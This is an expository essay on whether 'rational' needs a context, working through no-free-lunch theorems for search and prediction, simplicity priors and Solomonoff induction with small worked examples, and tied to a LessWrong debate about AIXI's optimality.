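# Can "rational" be defined without a context? No-free-lunch theorems and the limits of AIXI's optimality

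## The question and the terms it needs

In decision theory, economics and artificial intelligence, a rational agent picks the actions that best serve its goals, given what it knows. Textbooks usually apply this one standard to gamblers, firms and chess programs alike. Those who doubt that one standard can cover so much cite the no-free-lunch theorems, which are proofs that all algorithms of a given kind perform equally well when their performance is averaged over a class of problems in a specified way. Their opponents cite AIXI, an idealised agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, as optimal across every environment a computer program could simulate.

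A short comment on LessWrong, a forum about human reasoning and AI, mentions both pieces of mathematics. It appears under the post *If rationality is purely winning there is a minimal shared art*, and was apparently written by the post's own author to defend it. The commenter is arguing against a slogan popular on the forum, "rationality is systematized winning". According to another LessWrong post, *Rationality is not (exactly) Winning*, the slogan began as a corrective for people who clung to rituals of logic even when these got in the way of their goals. The commenter worries that what wins for a farmer close to starvation has little in common with what wins for a comfortable researcher, so a community devoted to "winning" has few techniques to share.

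The commenter argues from the no-free-lunch results that rationality is "a two place word", meaning that one needs a defined context before one can talk about what wins. The commenter also anticipates the objection that AIXI is optimal, replying that this means only that no algorithm is better over all problems, which leaves room for lots of other algorithms that are equally bad.

### Words with a hidden second place

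The question "is this child tall?" has no answer until someone names a comparison group. A child of 130 centimetres is tall for a six-year-old and short for a twelve-year-old. Tallness still isn't a matter of taste, because once the group is named, we can answer the question by measuring.

"Fit" works the same way. A camel is fit for a desert but not for pack ice. The LessWrong commenter uses fitness as the main analogy, and says that ants telling birds how to be fit would not be a productive conversation.

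Someone who holds this thesis can still agree that there are hard facts about which behaviour is rational once the context is fixed. "Context" here means everything one must specify before the claim "this agent does best" can be true or false.

Some words have a second place that speakers can usually leave unstated because everyone nearby fills it in the same way. "Up" points in nearly opposite directions in Spain and New Zealand, but two people moving a wardrobe don't need to say whose "up" they mean. Similarly, the commenter allows that all the problems in the world might have "sufficient shared context", in which case a general definition of rationality could make sense. Whether they do depends on what the world is like, and the two-place thesis alone doesn't settle it.

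### Agents, environments and a box with two levers

The mathematical results describe an agent and an environment that take turns, with the agent acting first. An agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment is whatever receives those actions and returns observations and rewards. A reward is a number that measures success at the task.

Suppose the environment is one of two boxes that look identical from the outside, each with two levers. In box A, the left lever pays a coin on every pull and the right lever never pays. In box B it is the other way round.

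A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history of actions, observations and rewards. "Always pull left" is a policy that ignores the history. "Pull left once, then keep pulling left if that gave a reward, and otherwise always pull right" is a policy that learns from it. We can call this second policy "left first" and its mirror image "right first".

To compare policies, we have to add up their rewards over time, usually with discounting, which makes later rewards count for less. If each pull counts half as much as the one before, a coin won on the first pull is worth 1, on the second 1/2, and on the third 1/4. A policy that wins on every pull forever then collects 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. Without discounting, every policy that keeps winning would collect an infinite total, so we couldn't use the totals to tell a good policy from a slightly better one. The value of a policy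 in an environment is the expected total of its discounted rewards.

The word "expected" makes no difference for these two boxes, because neither involves chance. If the good lever gave its reward only nine times in ten, at random, the expected value of pulling it for ever would be 1.8, although any particular run might bring more or less. A commenter under the LessWrong post *rationality is systematized winning* insists on this distinction, arguing that a rational agent maximises its expected success, while its actual success is partly out of its control.

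The last ingredient is the agent's ignorance. It doesn't know which box it faces. A prior is a set of weights for the members of a problem class (here, the two boxes) before any data arrive. If box A has weight *w*, box B has weight 1 − *w*, and each policy has a weighted value:

| Policy | Value in box A | Value in box B | Weighted value | At *w* = 0.8 | At *w* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 2 | 0 | 2*w* | 1.6 | 0.4 |
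| Always right | 0 | 2 | 2 − 2*w* | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Left first | 2 | 1 | 1 + *w* | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Right first | 1 | 2 | 2 − *w* | 1.2 | 1.8 |

In box B, "left first" loses the first coin, which costs it 1, and wins every coin after that. An agent does best with "left first" if it thinks box A is more likely, and with "right first" if it thinks box B is. The two tie at *w* = 1/2.

The two boxes form a tiny problem class. AIXI's class is vast, and describing it requires a universal Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that can run any program. Choosing one such machine is in effect choosing a programming language. Each environment in the class then corresponds to a program. Both boxes have very short programs, and so does a box whose payouts follow the digits of pi, while a box with a strong chess player inside needs a longer one. AIXI's prior uses program length to set the weights,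 giving shorter programs more weight.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

People who ask whether rationality is the same everywhere may be asking whether one formula defines it in every situation, whether one policy is best in every situation, or whether one ranking of policies from best to worst holds in every situation.

The lever boxes show that the answer can be yes for the formula but no for the policy and the ranking. The same formula, "choose the policy with the highest weighted value", applies to an agent with *w* = 0.8 and to one with *w* = 0.2, but the two agents pull different levers first. No policy is best in both boxes, because collecting the full 2 requires a first pull on the left in box A and on the right in box B. The ranking also changes with *w*. At *w* = 0.8 the order is "left first", "always left", "right first", "always right", and at *w* = 0.2 it is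 "right first", "always right", "left first", "always left".

The comments on another LessWrong post, *rationality and winning*, quote a definition of the formula kind, in which logic, Bayesian probability theory and Bayesian decision theory together define rationality. A Bayesian agent starts from a prior, revises it as evidence comes in, and takes the action with the highest expected value. The definition doesn't mention an environment, but it also leaves each agent to supply its own prior and goal.

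The policy question and the ranking question are more closely related. If one ranking held everywhere, its top policy would be best everywhere. But a policy can be best everywhere even if no single ranking holds everywhere. If each box had a sign naming the lever that pays, "read the sign" would earn 2 in both boxes and be the best policy in each, while "always left" and "always right" would still swap places below it. Some policies can also be compared in general even when no full ranking holds everywhere. "Left first" equals "always left" in box A and beats it in box B, so anyone who gives box B any weight has no reason to prefer "always left".

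Much of the argument under the original post looks different once these questions are separated. The commenter's chief opponent there holds that a choice such as whether to allow oneself to lie only sets the parameters of the game, and that rationality is the technique for finding the best way to play each resulting game. The opponent is therefore answering yes to the question about the formula, while the commenter, in appealing to no-free-lunch results, is answering no to the question about the policy, so the two don't contradict each other on this point.

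They come closer to really disagreeing over a thought experiment. The opponent imagines replacing an animal's brain with a perfectly rational circuit that uses exactly the same resources, and expects the animal to drive its ordinary relatives to extinction within two generations. The commenter replies that this would be true only by definition. Who is right depends on the circuit. If each species gets one suited to its own way of life, the claim is close to a tautology, as the commenter says. But if the same circuit outperforms the native brain in both the ant and the bird, the opponent has made a substantial claim about a general-purpose policy.

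### What a claim of optimality has to fix

The commenter treats context as a single variable, but it has at least six parts. Changing any one of them can change which policy "does best", even in an example as simple as the lever boxes.

- The first part is the problem class. Add a box C, which pays only when the agent pulls a different lever from last time. "Left first" earns just 1/2 there. A more watchful policy, which begins like "left first" but starts alternating if the right lever fails as well, earns 3/4 in box C and gives up nothing in A or B. With only two boxes, no policy could match "left first" in both and beat it in one.
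- Then there are the weights on the members of that class. Moving *w* from 0.8 to 0.2 replaces the winner.
- A claim also needs a notion of "best". With *w* = 0.8, "left first" has the highest weighted value of any policy. If "best" means the highest value in the worst case, "left first" and "right first" tie at 1. If it means only that no rival does at least as well in every box and better in one, both of them qualify again. The commenter's remark about AIXI turns on this gap: "nothing beats it" is weaker than "it beats everything else". (Which notions of "best" AIXI actually meets is a separate matter.)
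- The rivals matter too. Admit a policy that flips a fair coin to choose the first lever and learns from there. Its expected value is 1.5 in either box, so it overtakes both worst-case winners, which were winners only among policies that never randomise.
- So do resources. "Left first" needs a memory and "always left" doesn't. At *w* = 0.8 the memory brings in an extra 0.2, and if carrying it costs more than that, the simpler policy wins. The commenter makes the same point about animals: good models of the world are expensive to build and run, and in some contexts cheap and stupid beats expensive and smart.
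- Last comes the goal. An inspector who wants to observe as many failed pulls as possible reads the table upside down. In box A, "always right" becomes the ideal policy.

Speakers sometimes leave out one of these parts because the audience can fill it in, but the omission can also hide a disagreement. "AIXI is optimal" and "no algorithm is better than any other" both leave out most of them. The following sections discuss each part in turn.

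### The two positions

Defenders of a context-free standard hold that the standard is the formula, which takes priors and goals as inputs, much as one law of gravitation covers planets of different mass. Many would add that reason also constrains the inputs, mainly by favoring simple hypotheses, so two agents with the same evidence and the same goal should act alike. On this view, AIXI fully embodies the standard, and real agents approximate it more or less well.

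Someone who defends a relative standard replies that a formula with blanks recommends nothing until they are filled, and that different fillings rank different policies first. Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024), in *Winning isn't enough*, argue along these lines that "winning" offers very little guidance. Without further substantive assumptions, they say, it either allows a very wide range of beliefs and decisions to count as rational or sets an objective unrelated to what one ultimately cares about. They seek the missing guidance in principles such as Occam's razor, which favours simpler hypotheses, and the principle of indifference, which gives equal weight to possibilities one has no reason to distinguish. For the lever boxes, indifference means *w* = 1/2, the only setting at which "left first" and "right first" tie.

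## What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

The no-free-lunch theorems fall into two families. One is about search, where an algorithm looks for a good option among many. The other is about prediction, where a learner extends a pattern from cases it has seen to cases it hasn't. Both rest on simple counting. In the lecture slides *No Free Lunch*, Toussaint (2024) calls the theorem almost trivial and adds that the non-trivial part is what to make of it.

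David Wolpert published an early version of the no-free-lunch theorem for prediction in 1992 and a full treatment, *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, in 1996. In between, C. Schaffer published a variant as a "conservation law for generalization performance". Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) report in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* that Wolpert credits the computer scientist D. Haussler with the name "no free lunch". The search theorem, which is easier to picture, followed in 1997.

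### Searching for a good point

*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) starts with a finite set X of *n* points and a finite set Y of *k* possible values. A function *f* assigns a value to each point, so there are k^n possible functions. An optimization algorithm can discover the values of *f* only by querying points one at a time.

An algorithm here is a rule that chooses the next point to query based on the points queried so far and their values. It never queries the same point twice. Its score can be any function of the sequence of values returned, such as the highest value.

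Now take any two such algorithms *a* and *b*, any number of queries *m*, and any sequence *v* of *m* values. The theorem is that

Σ_f P(v | f, m, a) = Σ_f P(v | f, m, b)

where the sum runs over all k^n functions, and P(v | f, m, a) is the probability that algorithm *a* sees exactly the sequence *v* in its first *m* queries of *f*. If neither algorithm uses chance, each of these probabilities is 0 or 1, so the two sums just count functions. Every sequence of values turns up on equally many functions, whichever algorithm does the looking. Since the score depends only on the sequence, all algorithms have the same average score, and the same spread of scores around it.

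The proof is by induction on the number of queries. Whichever point *x* the algorithm queries first, exactly k^(n−1) functions have a given value there, because a function can take any values at the other n−1 points. After *m* queries, the functions that fit the observed values agree on those *m* points and take every possible combination of values on the rest. They therefore divide equally among the *k* possible values at whichever unvisited point the algorithm queries next. By induction, each sequence of *m* values is produced by exactly k^(n−m) functions. A clever choice of the next point can't help, because the observed values carry no information about the values at unvisited points.

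We can check this by hand with three points in a row and the values 0 and 1. The eight possible functions are 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110 and 111. If the goal is to find a 1, a single query at the left end succeeds on the four functions that begin with 1, and a query at either of the other positions also succeeds on four. Choosing the second query based on the first result doesn't help either. One algorithm starts at the left end, then tries the middle if it found a 1 and the right end if it found a 0. Another always tries the left end and then the middle. Both produce each of the sequences 00, 01, 10 and 11 on exactly two functions, so both find at least one 1 on six of the eight.

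Things change if we keep only the four functions that never decrease from left to right, which are 000, 001, 011 and 111:

| Where the one query goes | Successes on all 8 functions | On the 4 non-decreasing ones | On the other 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left end | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Middle | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Right end | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Someone who knows that the function never decreases should query the right end. But querying the right end does worse on the other functions, by the same total amount that it does better on the non-decreasing ones. Wolpert and Macready proved that this balance holds for every algorithm and every way of splitting the functions into two groups.

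Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, describes a consequence that people tend to find harder to accept. Suppose the goal is to find low values. A hill-descending algorithm moves to the lowest neighbouring point, and a hill-ascending one moves towards high values. Over all functions, the hill-ascending algorithm's wins against the hill-descending one equal its losses when each is weighted by its size.

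None of this makes the choice of algorithm unimportant in practice. If P(f) is the weight of function *f*, an algorithm's expected score is

Σ_f P(f) × (its score on f)

The scores depend only on the algorithm, and the weights depend only on the world where someone uses it. Wolpert and Macready read the formula geometrically, as a measure of how well the list of scores lines up with the list of weights. On their account, decades of research on the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities) have produced algorithms that line up with the kinds of city maps those researchers care about. The researchers chose their algorithms as if they had a P(f) in mind, though they never wrote one down.

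The theorem also counts only distinct queries. It leaves out computing time and the repeated queries that many real algorithms make, both of which matter in practice. Querying the left end twice finds a 1 in only four of the eight functions, while querying any two different points finds one in six. So even if all the functions have equal weight, a searcher that repeats queries can do worse than one that doesn't.

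### Predicting an unseen case

The version for prediction uses the same count. Ebtekar, Hutter (who defined AIXI) and Sutherland state it in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) for a function with *n* inputs and *k* possible outputs. After a learner has observed the outputs for *m* inputs, exactly k^(n−m) functions still fit. At any input it hasn't observed, these functions split evenly, with k^(n−m−1) giving each possible output.

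In their example, inputs and outputs both run from 0 to 18, and the learner has seen that 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8 and 11 goes to 11. The learner must now predict what 0 goes to. About 288 quintillion functions (19^16) fit the three observations, and they divide into nineteen equal groups of about 15 quintillion, one for each possible answer, including 0, which most people would choose.

Two of the functions that fit are f(x) = x and f(x) = x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11) modulo 19, where "modulo 19" means taking the remainder after division by 19. The added product is zero only at the three observed inputs, so both functions match the data, but at 0 the second gives 9 instead of 0.

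A statistician might reply that the second function is suspect because it comes from a much larger family. There are 130,321 cubic polynomials modulo 19 and only 361 straight lines, and a small family that fits the data is less likely to fit by luck. Ebtekar and colleagues answer that the second function also belongs to a family of 361, the polynomials that begin x³ − 4x² and end in any linear expression. They admit that they built this family after seeing the data, but argue that nothing in the formal theory separates it from the family of straight lines. Which family predicts better depends on whether the truth is f(x) = x or the second function. Choosing between them requires an inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one prediction to another when the data allow both.

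Neither Bayesian nor frequentist statistics supplies the bias. A Bayesian who starts with equal weights on all the functions still assigns a probability of 1/19 to each answer at each unseen input after any number of observations. A frequentist can draw hypotheses at random until one passes a test on held-out data. That hypothesis is right at the held-out inputs, but it is still arbitrary everywhere else.

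Sterkenburg and Grünwald give an even smaller example, in which someone guesses each morning whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible rules for guessing from the previous days. Each rule is right on all three days in one history, wrong on all three in another, makes one mistake in three of the remaining histories, and makes two mistakes in the other three. The rules "tomorrow will be like today" and "tomorrow will be the opposite of today" both have this record.

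The same goes for methods that choose between learning algorithms. Cross-validation holds back part of the data, trains several algorithms on the rest, and keeps the one that predicts the held-back part best. Anti-cross-validation keeps the one that predicts it worst. Under equal weights the two have the same average error on new cases, and it's easy to construct a world in which anti-cross-validation does better. Suppose the first ten inputs give 0 and all later ones give 1, and the candidates are a rule that predicts the most common output so far and a rule that predicts the least common. The first rule is always right on the first ten inputs, so cross-validation picks it and is wrong about every later input. Anti-cross-validation picks the second rule and gets every later input right. *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (Wolpert, 2021) uses the same pair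 of rules to prove the more general result that there is a single prior under which anti-cross-validation does better than coin-flipping and cross-validation does worse.

The theorem counts errors only on inputs outside the training data, because otherwise a learner that memorized the data would beat one that didn't. It also requires a suitable measure of error, such as the number of wrong answers. Squared error is unsuitable because a learner can reduce it by always guessing a middle value, without learning anything from the data. For example, if the possible outputs are 0, 1 and 2, and all are equally likely, always guessing 1 gives an average squared error of 2/3, while always guessing 0 gives 5/3.

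### Learning from past problems

A natural reply is that straight lines have worked well on thousands of earlier problems, and perhaps that record justifies preferring them on the next one.

Ebtekar and colleagues prove a corollary that counters this reply. Suppose a learner faces a sequence of *N* prediction problems and has seen the whole function for each of the first *m*. If we number every possible function, the sequence defines a new function that maps each problem to the number of its function. The counting result applies to this new function too, so the possible continuations are split evenly among all the functions the next problem could have.

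Suppose every list of eleven three-point functions is equally likely at the start, and the first ten functions all turn out to be non-decreasing. The eleventh is still equally likely to be any of the eight, so the chance that it is non-decreasing is 4 in 8, as it was before the first problem.

Wolpert's 2020 chapter tells the same story about two professors who design search algorithms. Professor Smith's designs have beaten Professor Jones's on most past problems. One rule predicts that Smith will go on winning, and a second predicts that their fortunes will suddenly reverse. There are as many universes in which the second rule does better as universes in which the first does, even if Jones always hands in random search. (Wolpert declines to consider what this implies for tenure decisions.)

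Evolution doesn't avoid this limit either. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with some function from the 19-point example. Every day the environment presents one number, and only the creatures whose function returns that same number survive. After the inputs 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors are right about those three. But if the founding population contained every function in equal numbers, only one in nineteen of these survivors gets through the fourth day, the same rate as chance. Selection works better if simple functions were common among the founders, but that bias exists before any learning begins. Ebtekar and colleagues think real biology started with such a bias, because molecules can form simple computing machines more easily than complicated ones.

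I find this corollary more troubling for a context-free standard of rationality than the original theorem, because it rules out the most obvious way of learning the missing context from experience.

### Which classes of problems the theorem covers

Nobody cares about all functions equally, so it matters whether the search theorem still holds for a smaller class. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley showed in 2001 that, with equal weights on the members of a class, all search algorithms perform equally if and only if the class is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling any member's values among the points always gives another function in the class. For example, 001 can be shuffled into 010 or 100, so the class {001, 010, 100} is closed. Whichever point a search queries first, it finds the 1 on exactly one of the three functions. The class of non-decreasing functions isn't closed, because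 it contains 001 but not 010.

Igel and Toussaint (2004), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, extend the condition to unequal weights. The result holds exactly when functions that are shuffles of each other have the same weight. Marshall and Hinton (2009), in *Beyond No Free Lunch*, call such weights block uniform. For example, if 000 has a weight of 0.4, 111 has a weight of 0, and the other six functions have 0.1 each, a first query still finds a 1 with probability 0.3 at every position.

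A short proof shows that no weaker condition is enough. Suppose *g* is a shuffle of *f* but has a different weight. Let one algorithm read the points in a fixed order, and let another read them in the shuffled order that gives it the same sequence of values from *g* as the first gets from *f*. If the score is 1 for getting that sequence and 0 otherwise, the first algorithm's expected score is the weight of *f* and the second's is the weight of *g*, so their expected scores differ.

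In *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, Igel and Toussaint (2001) showed by counting that few classes meet the condition. Every closed class is a union of blocks, where a block contains all the functions that take the same values equally often. Our eight functions form four blocks, one for each possible number of 1s, from zero to three. A closed class can include or leave out each block, so there are 2^4 − 1 = 15 non-empty closed classes, out of 2^8 − 1 = 255 non-empty classes. With ten points instead of three, there are 2,047 non-empty closed classes, and the total number of non-empty classes has 309 digits.

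That count is a weak argument by itself, since nobody chooses a class of problems at random. Igel and Toussaint recognise this and add a better argument. In most practical problems, some points are neighbours and others aren't, and the functions' values depend in some way on which points are neighbours. On a map of gentle hills, for example, the highest point is never right beside the lowest. Shuffling the heights could put them side by side, so the class of gentle maps isn't closed under shuffling. Many other limits on how rugged a function may be also define classes that aren't closed.

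Showing that the theorem fails for a class of functions doesn't tell us which algorithm to use on it. Suppose we know only that a function assigns 0 or 1 to each of three points and never both rises and falls. That leaves six functions (all except 010 and 101), and this class isn't closed under permutation, so the theorem doesn't apply. A single query still finds a 1 on three of the six, whichever point we pick. With two queries, the choice of points matters. Querying the two ends finds a 1 on five functions, while querying either pair of neighbours finds one on only four. Igel and Toussaint say that violating the condition guarantees only the possibility of a "Free Appetizer". Wolpert and Macready insist that structure justifies an algorithm only if someone knows what the structure is and uses it to choose the algorithm.

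Closure under permutation is also a condition for no free lunch in search, not prediction. The class {000, 111} is closed, so all search algorithms do equally well on it, but a learner that has seen one value can predict the other two with certainty. Prediction is hopeless only if the values already seen give no information about the rest, as when independent tosses of a fair coin determine every value.

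### Equal on average, or merely beatable

Learning theorists also use the name "no free lunch" for the result that every learner fails on some problem that another learner handles well. This result involves no averaging over problems.

We can get a simple version from the same counting. Suppose a learner sees the values of a function, each 0 or 1, on half of its inputs and remembers them perfectly. Averaged over all such functions, it is wrong on half of the unseen inputs, so its average error over all inputs is 1/4. At least one function must therefore give it an error of 1/4 or more. A rival that ignores the data and always outputs that function makes no mistakes on it.

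This result needs no weights, which makes it harder to dispute, but it also proves less. One learner could still beat another on nearly every problem. For the lever boxes, the equivalent result is that no policy collects the full 2 in both boxes. This does not support the idea that all policies are equally good.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the lesson worth keeping is that no learner that takes only data as input can be universal. They reject the claim that "all learning algorithms are equivalent" because it depends on equal weights, which they regard as unmotivated and, in effect, as an assumption that learning is impossible. Many standard methods also take a model chosen by the user as input, and they argue that we can fairly ask such a method to do as well as possible relative to that model. By this test, cross-validation is better than anti-cross-validation. Their position resembles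 the view that rationality is a formula with blanks, except that they are content to have the blanks filled in separately for each application.

### Settings that escape

For some tasks, one algorithm can beat another even when all problems count equally. One example is co-evolutionary search, in which candidates improve by playing against each other, as when a program learns a game by playing copies of itself. Wolpert and Macready studied this case in a later paper, *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*, and Wolpert confirmed in a 2021 paper that the theorems don't apply there.

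A small game shows how this can happen. There are two champions, A and B, and two opponents. Each champion either beats or loses to each opponent, which makes 16 possible tables of results. We may watch two games before naming a champion, and we succeed only if that champion beats both opponents. Suppose we watch A play both. A sensible rule names A if it won twice and B otherwise, and succeeds on 7 of the 16 tables. A perverse rule names A if it lost at least once and B otherwise, and succeeds on only 1. What we saw can help us here because the score depends on which champion we name afterwards, whereas the search theorem assumed that the score depends only on the values seen during the search.

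Continuous problems are more disputed. According to Toussaint's slides, Auger and Teytaud argue that when the points form a continuum, no mathematically proper distribution over functions satisfies the theorem's condition. Toussaint replies that the main point still holds, because an algorithm can't be smart if points some distance apart carry no information about each other.

### What follows for "rational"

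The search theorem also covers the agents of the previous section, which choose actions rather than query points. Suppose an agent makes three pulls on the two levers, and an environment is any rule that assigns a reward of 0 or 1 to each possible series of pulls so far. There are 14 such series (2 of length one, 4 of length two and 8 of length three), so there are 2^14 = 16,384 environments. The series grows with each pull, so the agent never meets the same one twice. The agent is therefore a searcher that never revisits a point, and the theorem implies that every policy has the same average value across these environments.

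If each pull counts half as much as the one before, that value is 0.875. Here are three policies, first over the two lever boxes with equal weights and then over all the environments:

| Policy for three pulls | Average over boxes A and B | Average over all 16,384 environments |
|---|---|---|
| Left first, then learn | 1.25 | 0.875 |
| Always left | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Left first, then leave a lever that pays and stay with one that fails | 0.5 | 0.875 |

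The third policy is an anti-learner, and it is as good as the learner when all problems count equally. The LessWrong commenter is therefore right that, under this weighting, nothing in the mathematics makes one policy more rational than another. Someone who wants to call the learner rational and the anti-learner irrational has to specify which environments matter more.

The theorems don't rule out an algorithm that does well across the board in a world with structure, though people often think they do. The table shows why. The learner doesn't need to know which lever gives rewards. It does well in both boxes because, in each, a lever that gave a reward before will give one again. It can do as well on many other tasks in which the past resembles the future. It fails in environments where a reward is a sign that the lever is about to stop giving them, but if such environments never come up,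 those failures don't affect its performance.

The learner's loss is small even when every environment is counted. It gains a total of 0.75 coins over the common average in the two boxes, so it must fall a total of 0.75 coins below that average across the other 16,382 environments. That is an average loss of less than a ten-thousandth of a coin per environment.

Wolpert objects to readers who dismiss the theorems because the real world doesn't weight all functions equally. He says he used equal weights as a mathematical tool, not as a belief about the universe. He also shows that all algorithms again perform equally well if we average over all possible priors instead of all possible functions, so merely knowing that the true prior isn't uniform doesn't favour any of them. This is correct, but his proof works because averaging evenly over all priors gives each function the same average weight.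 Someone who sees no reason to weight all functions equally will probably see no reason to weight all priors equally either.

The claim that no algorithm is better than any other is therefore false under some choices of problem class, weights or scoring method. People who defend a context-free standard and think it is rational to favour simple hypotheses can accept all of these theorems, but they must get their weights from something other than the data.

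## Weighting problems by simplicity

Occam's razor is the usual candidate for choosing weights independently of the data. Using it in a proof requires a definition of simplicity that covers every possible function or sequence. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin independently found one in the 1960s, based on the length of computer programs.

### Program length as a measure of simplicity

The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it on a given reference machine. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) compare a string of a million ones with a record of a million coin tosses. The phrase "one million ones" fully describes the first string, while the second probably has no description much shorter than itself. A simplicity prior gives each object a weight proportional to 2^(−K), so each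 extra bit in the shortest program halves the weight.

Most strings are as patternless as the coin tosses. There are 2^n strings of *n* bits but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than *n* − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program that saves more than 10 bits. Weighting all strings equally therefore puts almost all the weight on patternless ones. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) gives this as one explanation of why optimisation is so hard under equal weights.

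Real universal machines are too complicated for hand calculation, but a toy machine shows the idea. It prints three-bit strings, which can stand for the eight functions of the previous section. If a program starts with 0, the machine reads one more bit and prints it three times. If it starts with 1, the machine reads three more bits and prints them unchanged.

| String | Programs | K | 2^(−K) | Chance of this output from coin flips |
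|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 00 and 1000 | 2 | 1/4 | 5/16 |
| 111 | 01 and 1111 | 2 | 1/4 | 5/16 |
| Each of the other six | 1 followed by the string | 4 | 1/16 | 1/16 |

The last column gives the chance that the machine prints the string when coin flips supply the program. This counts every program that prints the string, not just the shortest. The short guide *Algorithmic Information Theory* presents this version, which Solomonoff used, as a compromise between Occam's razor and Epicurus' principle of keeping all explanations that fit the data. On a universal machine, it agrees with the shortest-program version up to a constant factor.

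Suppose the first two values are 0 and 0. With equal weights, the third value is equally likely to be 0 or 1. With the coin-flip weights, 000 has five times the weight of 001, so the chance of another 0 is 5/6. Over all eight strings, the coin-flip weights make the rule "the third value repeats the second" right with probability 3/4 and its opposite right with probability 1/4, while equal weights give both rules a probability of 1/2.

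Search algorithms still perform equally well on average, because this machine gives the same weight to strings that are rearrangements of each other, such as 001 and 010. This equal weighting is Igel and Toussaint's condition for no free lunch in search.

### A small advantage in classification

Lattimore and Hutter study classification, the previous section's task of predicting unseen cases, with two possible outputs, called labels. A learner's loss is the proportion of unseen inputs it gets wrong, so under equal weights every learner has an expected loss of 1/2. Suppose instead that the weights come from programs on a universal machine, and the learner sees all but a fixed number of the labels. Lattimore and Hutter prove that some learner then has an expected loss below 1/2, provided there are enough inputs.

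Their proof relies on the function that is 1 everywhere. A short program can compute this function however many inputs there are, but a function with a few exceptions usually needs extra bits to locate them. A learner that has seen only 1s therefore gains by guessing 1 again. The proof doesn't show how far below 1/2 the loss falls, and the two researchers call the result "extremely weak".

They get a stronger result for an algorithm that picks the simplest function that fits the training data. If the inputs are easy to describe, and the learner sees the labels of a small fraction of a large number of them, its loss is at most roughly 2K divided by the number of training examples, where K is the complexity of the true function. With a 1,000-bit function and 100,000 examples out of a million inputs, that is about 2%. The exact bound also contains constants, which they put at around 100 to 500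 bits. The bound holds for every function, not just on average, though for a patternless function it is too large to be useful.

It does require good training data. In one of their examples, the inputs are the sixteen strings of four bits, and the label is the first bit. If the learner trains only on the eight strings that start with 0, the simplest function that fits is probably "always 0", which is wrong on the other eight. Choosing the training inputs by coin toss makes this kind of failure unlikely when there are many inputs.

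Nobody can run the algorithm exactly, because it is computable only in the limit. To find the simplest function, we would run all programs in parallel and keep the shortest one so far whose output fits the data. This choice improves as more programs finish and is eventually correct. But some programs never finish, and no general method can identify all of them, so we can never be sure that a shorter program won't turn up later. Lattimore and Hutter suggest standard compression software as a practical approximation.

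### A limited advantage in search

Everitt and colleagues ask how much the simplicity prior helps a search for a function's highest value. They first show that it helps once the search space is large enough. Their argument compares two functions that are 0 everywhere except for a single 1. If the 1 is at the first point, the function's program has a fixed length, say 20 bits, whatever the size of the space. But for at least one other position of the 1, the program must be at least log₂ *n* − 1 bits long, where *n* is the number of points. Beyond about two million points, that exceeds 20 bits, so the two functions have different weights even though they are shuffles of each other.

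The same kind of function also limits the advantage. When a single 1 could be anywhere, each 0 the searcher sees reveals almost nothing about where the 1 is, so finding it takes (*n* + 1)/2 queries on average. These "needle-in-a-haystack" functions are simple, since a program only has to specify the needle's position. Each one's weight shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n*, but there are *n* of them, so their combined weight never falls below some constant. If that constant is 1/1,000, every strategy needs at least 500 queries on average in a space of a million points. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the expected number of queries grows in proportion to *n* for any strategy, even an incomputable one. This is also true of random search, so using the simplicity prior can improve on it by at most a constant factor.

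That factor may still be very large. Everitt and colleagues give a second argument for computable algorithms. Given an algorithm's code, a short program can simulate it on every possible function and output one on which it finds the maximum last. This worst function is therefore also simple, and its weight makes the expected number of queries grow with *n*. But for an algorithm of 100 bits, the guaranteed growth is only about 2^(−100) queries per point, or one query in a space of 2^100 points. They therefore describe this growth as mainly of theoretical importance.

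The needle functions show that simple problems aren't always easy. Always guessing 0 predicts a needle function's values with a single mistake, but finding the needle requires searching half the space on average. A simplicity prior therefore doesn't specify the whole context, because its usefulness also depends on the task.

### Solomonoff induction

Predicting a sequence is the task for which the simplicity prior has the strongest guarantees. The predictor guesses the next digit, sees the true one, and moves on to the one after. Solomonoff induction makes each guess with a mixture of all hypotheses that a program can express:

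ξ(x) = Σ_ν w_ν · ν(x)

Here *x* is the sequence so far, ν(*x*) is the probability that hypothesis ν assigns to it, and w_ν is the hypothesis's weight, 2^(−K(ν)). The predicted probability that the next digit is *a* is ξ(*xa*)/ξ(*x*), where *xa* is *x* followed by *a*. Hypotheses that predicted the earlier digits well gain influence relative to the others.

The number of mistakes is easiest to bound when the digits are 0s and 1s and each hypothesis predicts them with certainty. When the mixture guesses wrong, the new digit refutes all the hypotheses behind that guess, which removes at least half of the remaining weight. The true hypothesis is never refuted, so the remaining weight can't fall below its weight of 2^(−K), and the mixture can make at most K mistakes. For a sequence with a 100-bit program, it makes at most 100 mistakes, even if the sequence goes on forever.

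In *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, Hutter proves a similar bound for sequences that involve chance. The squared gaps between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones, summed over all time, have an expected total of at most K × ln 2, or about 69 for a 100-bit hypothesis. If a predictor who knew the true probabilities would make a million mistakes, then by Hutter's bound the mixture would make at most about 16,800 more, or 1.7%. Hutter assumes only that the mixture includes the true hypothesis.

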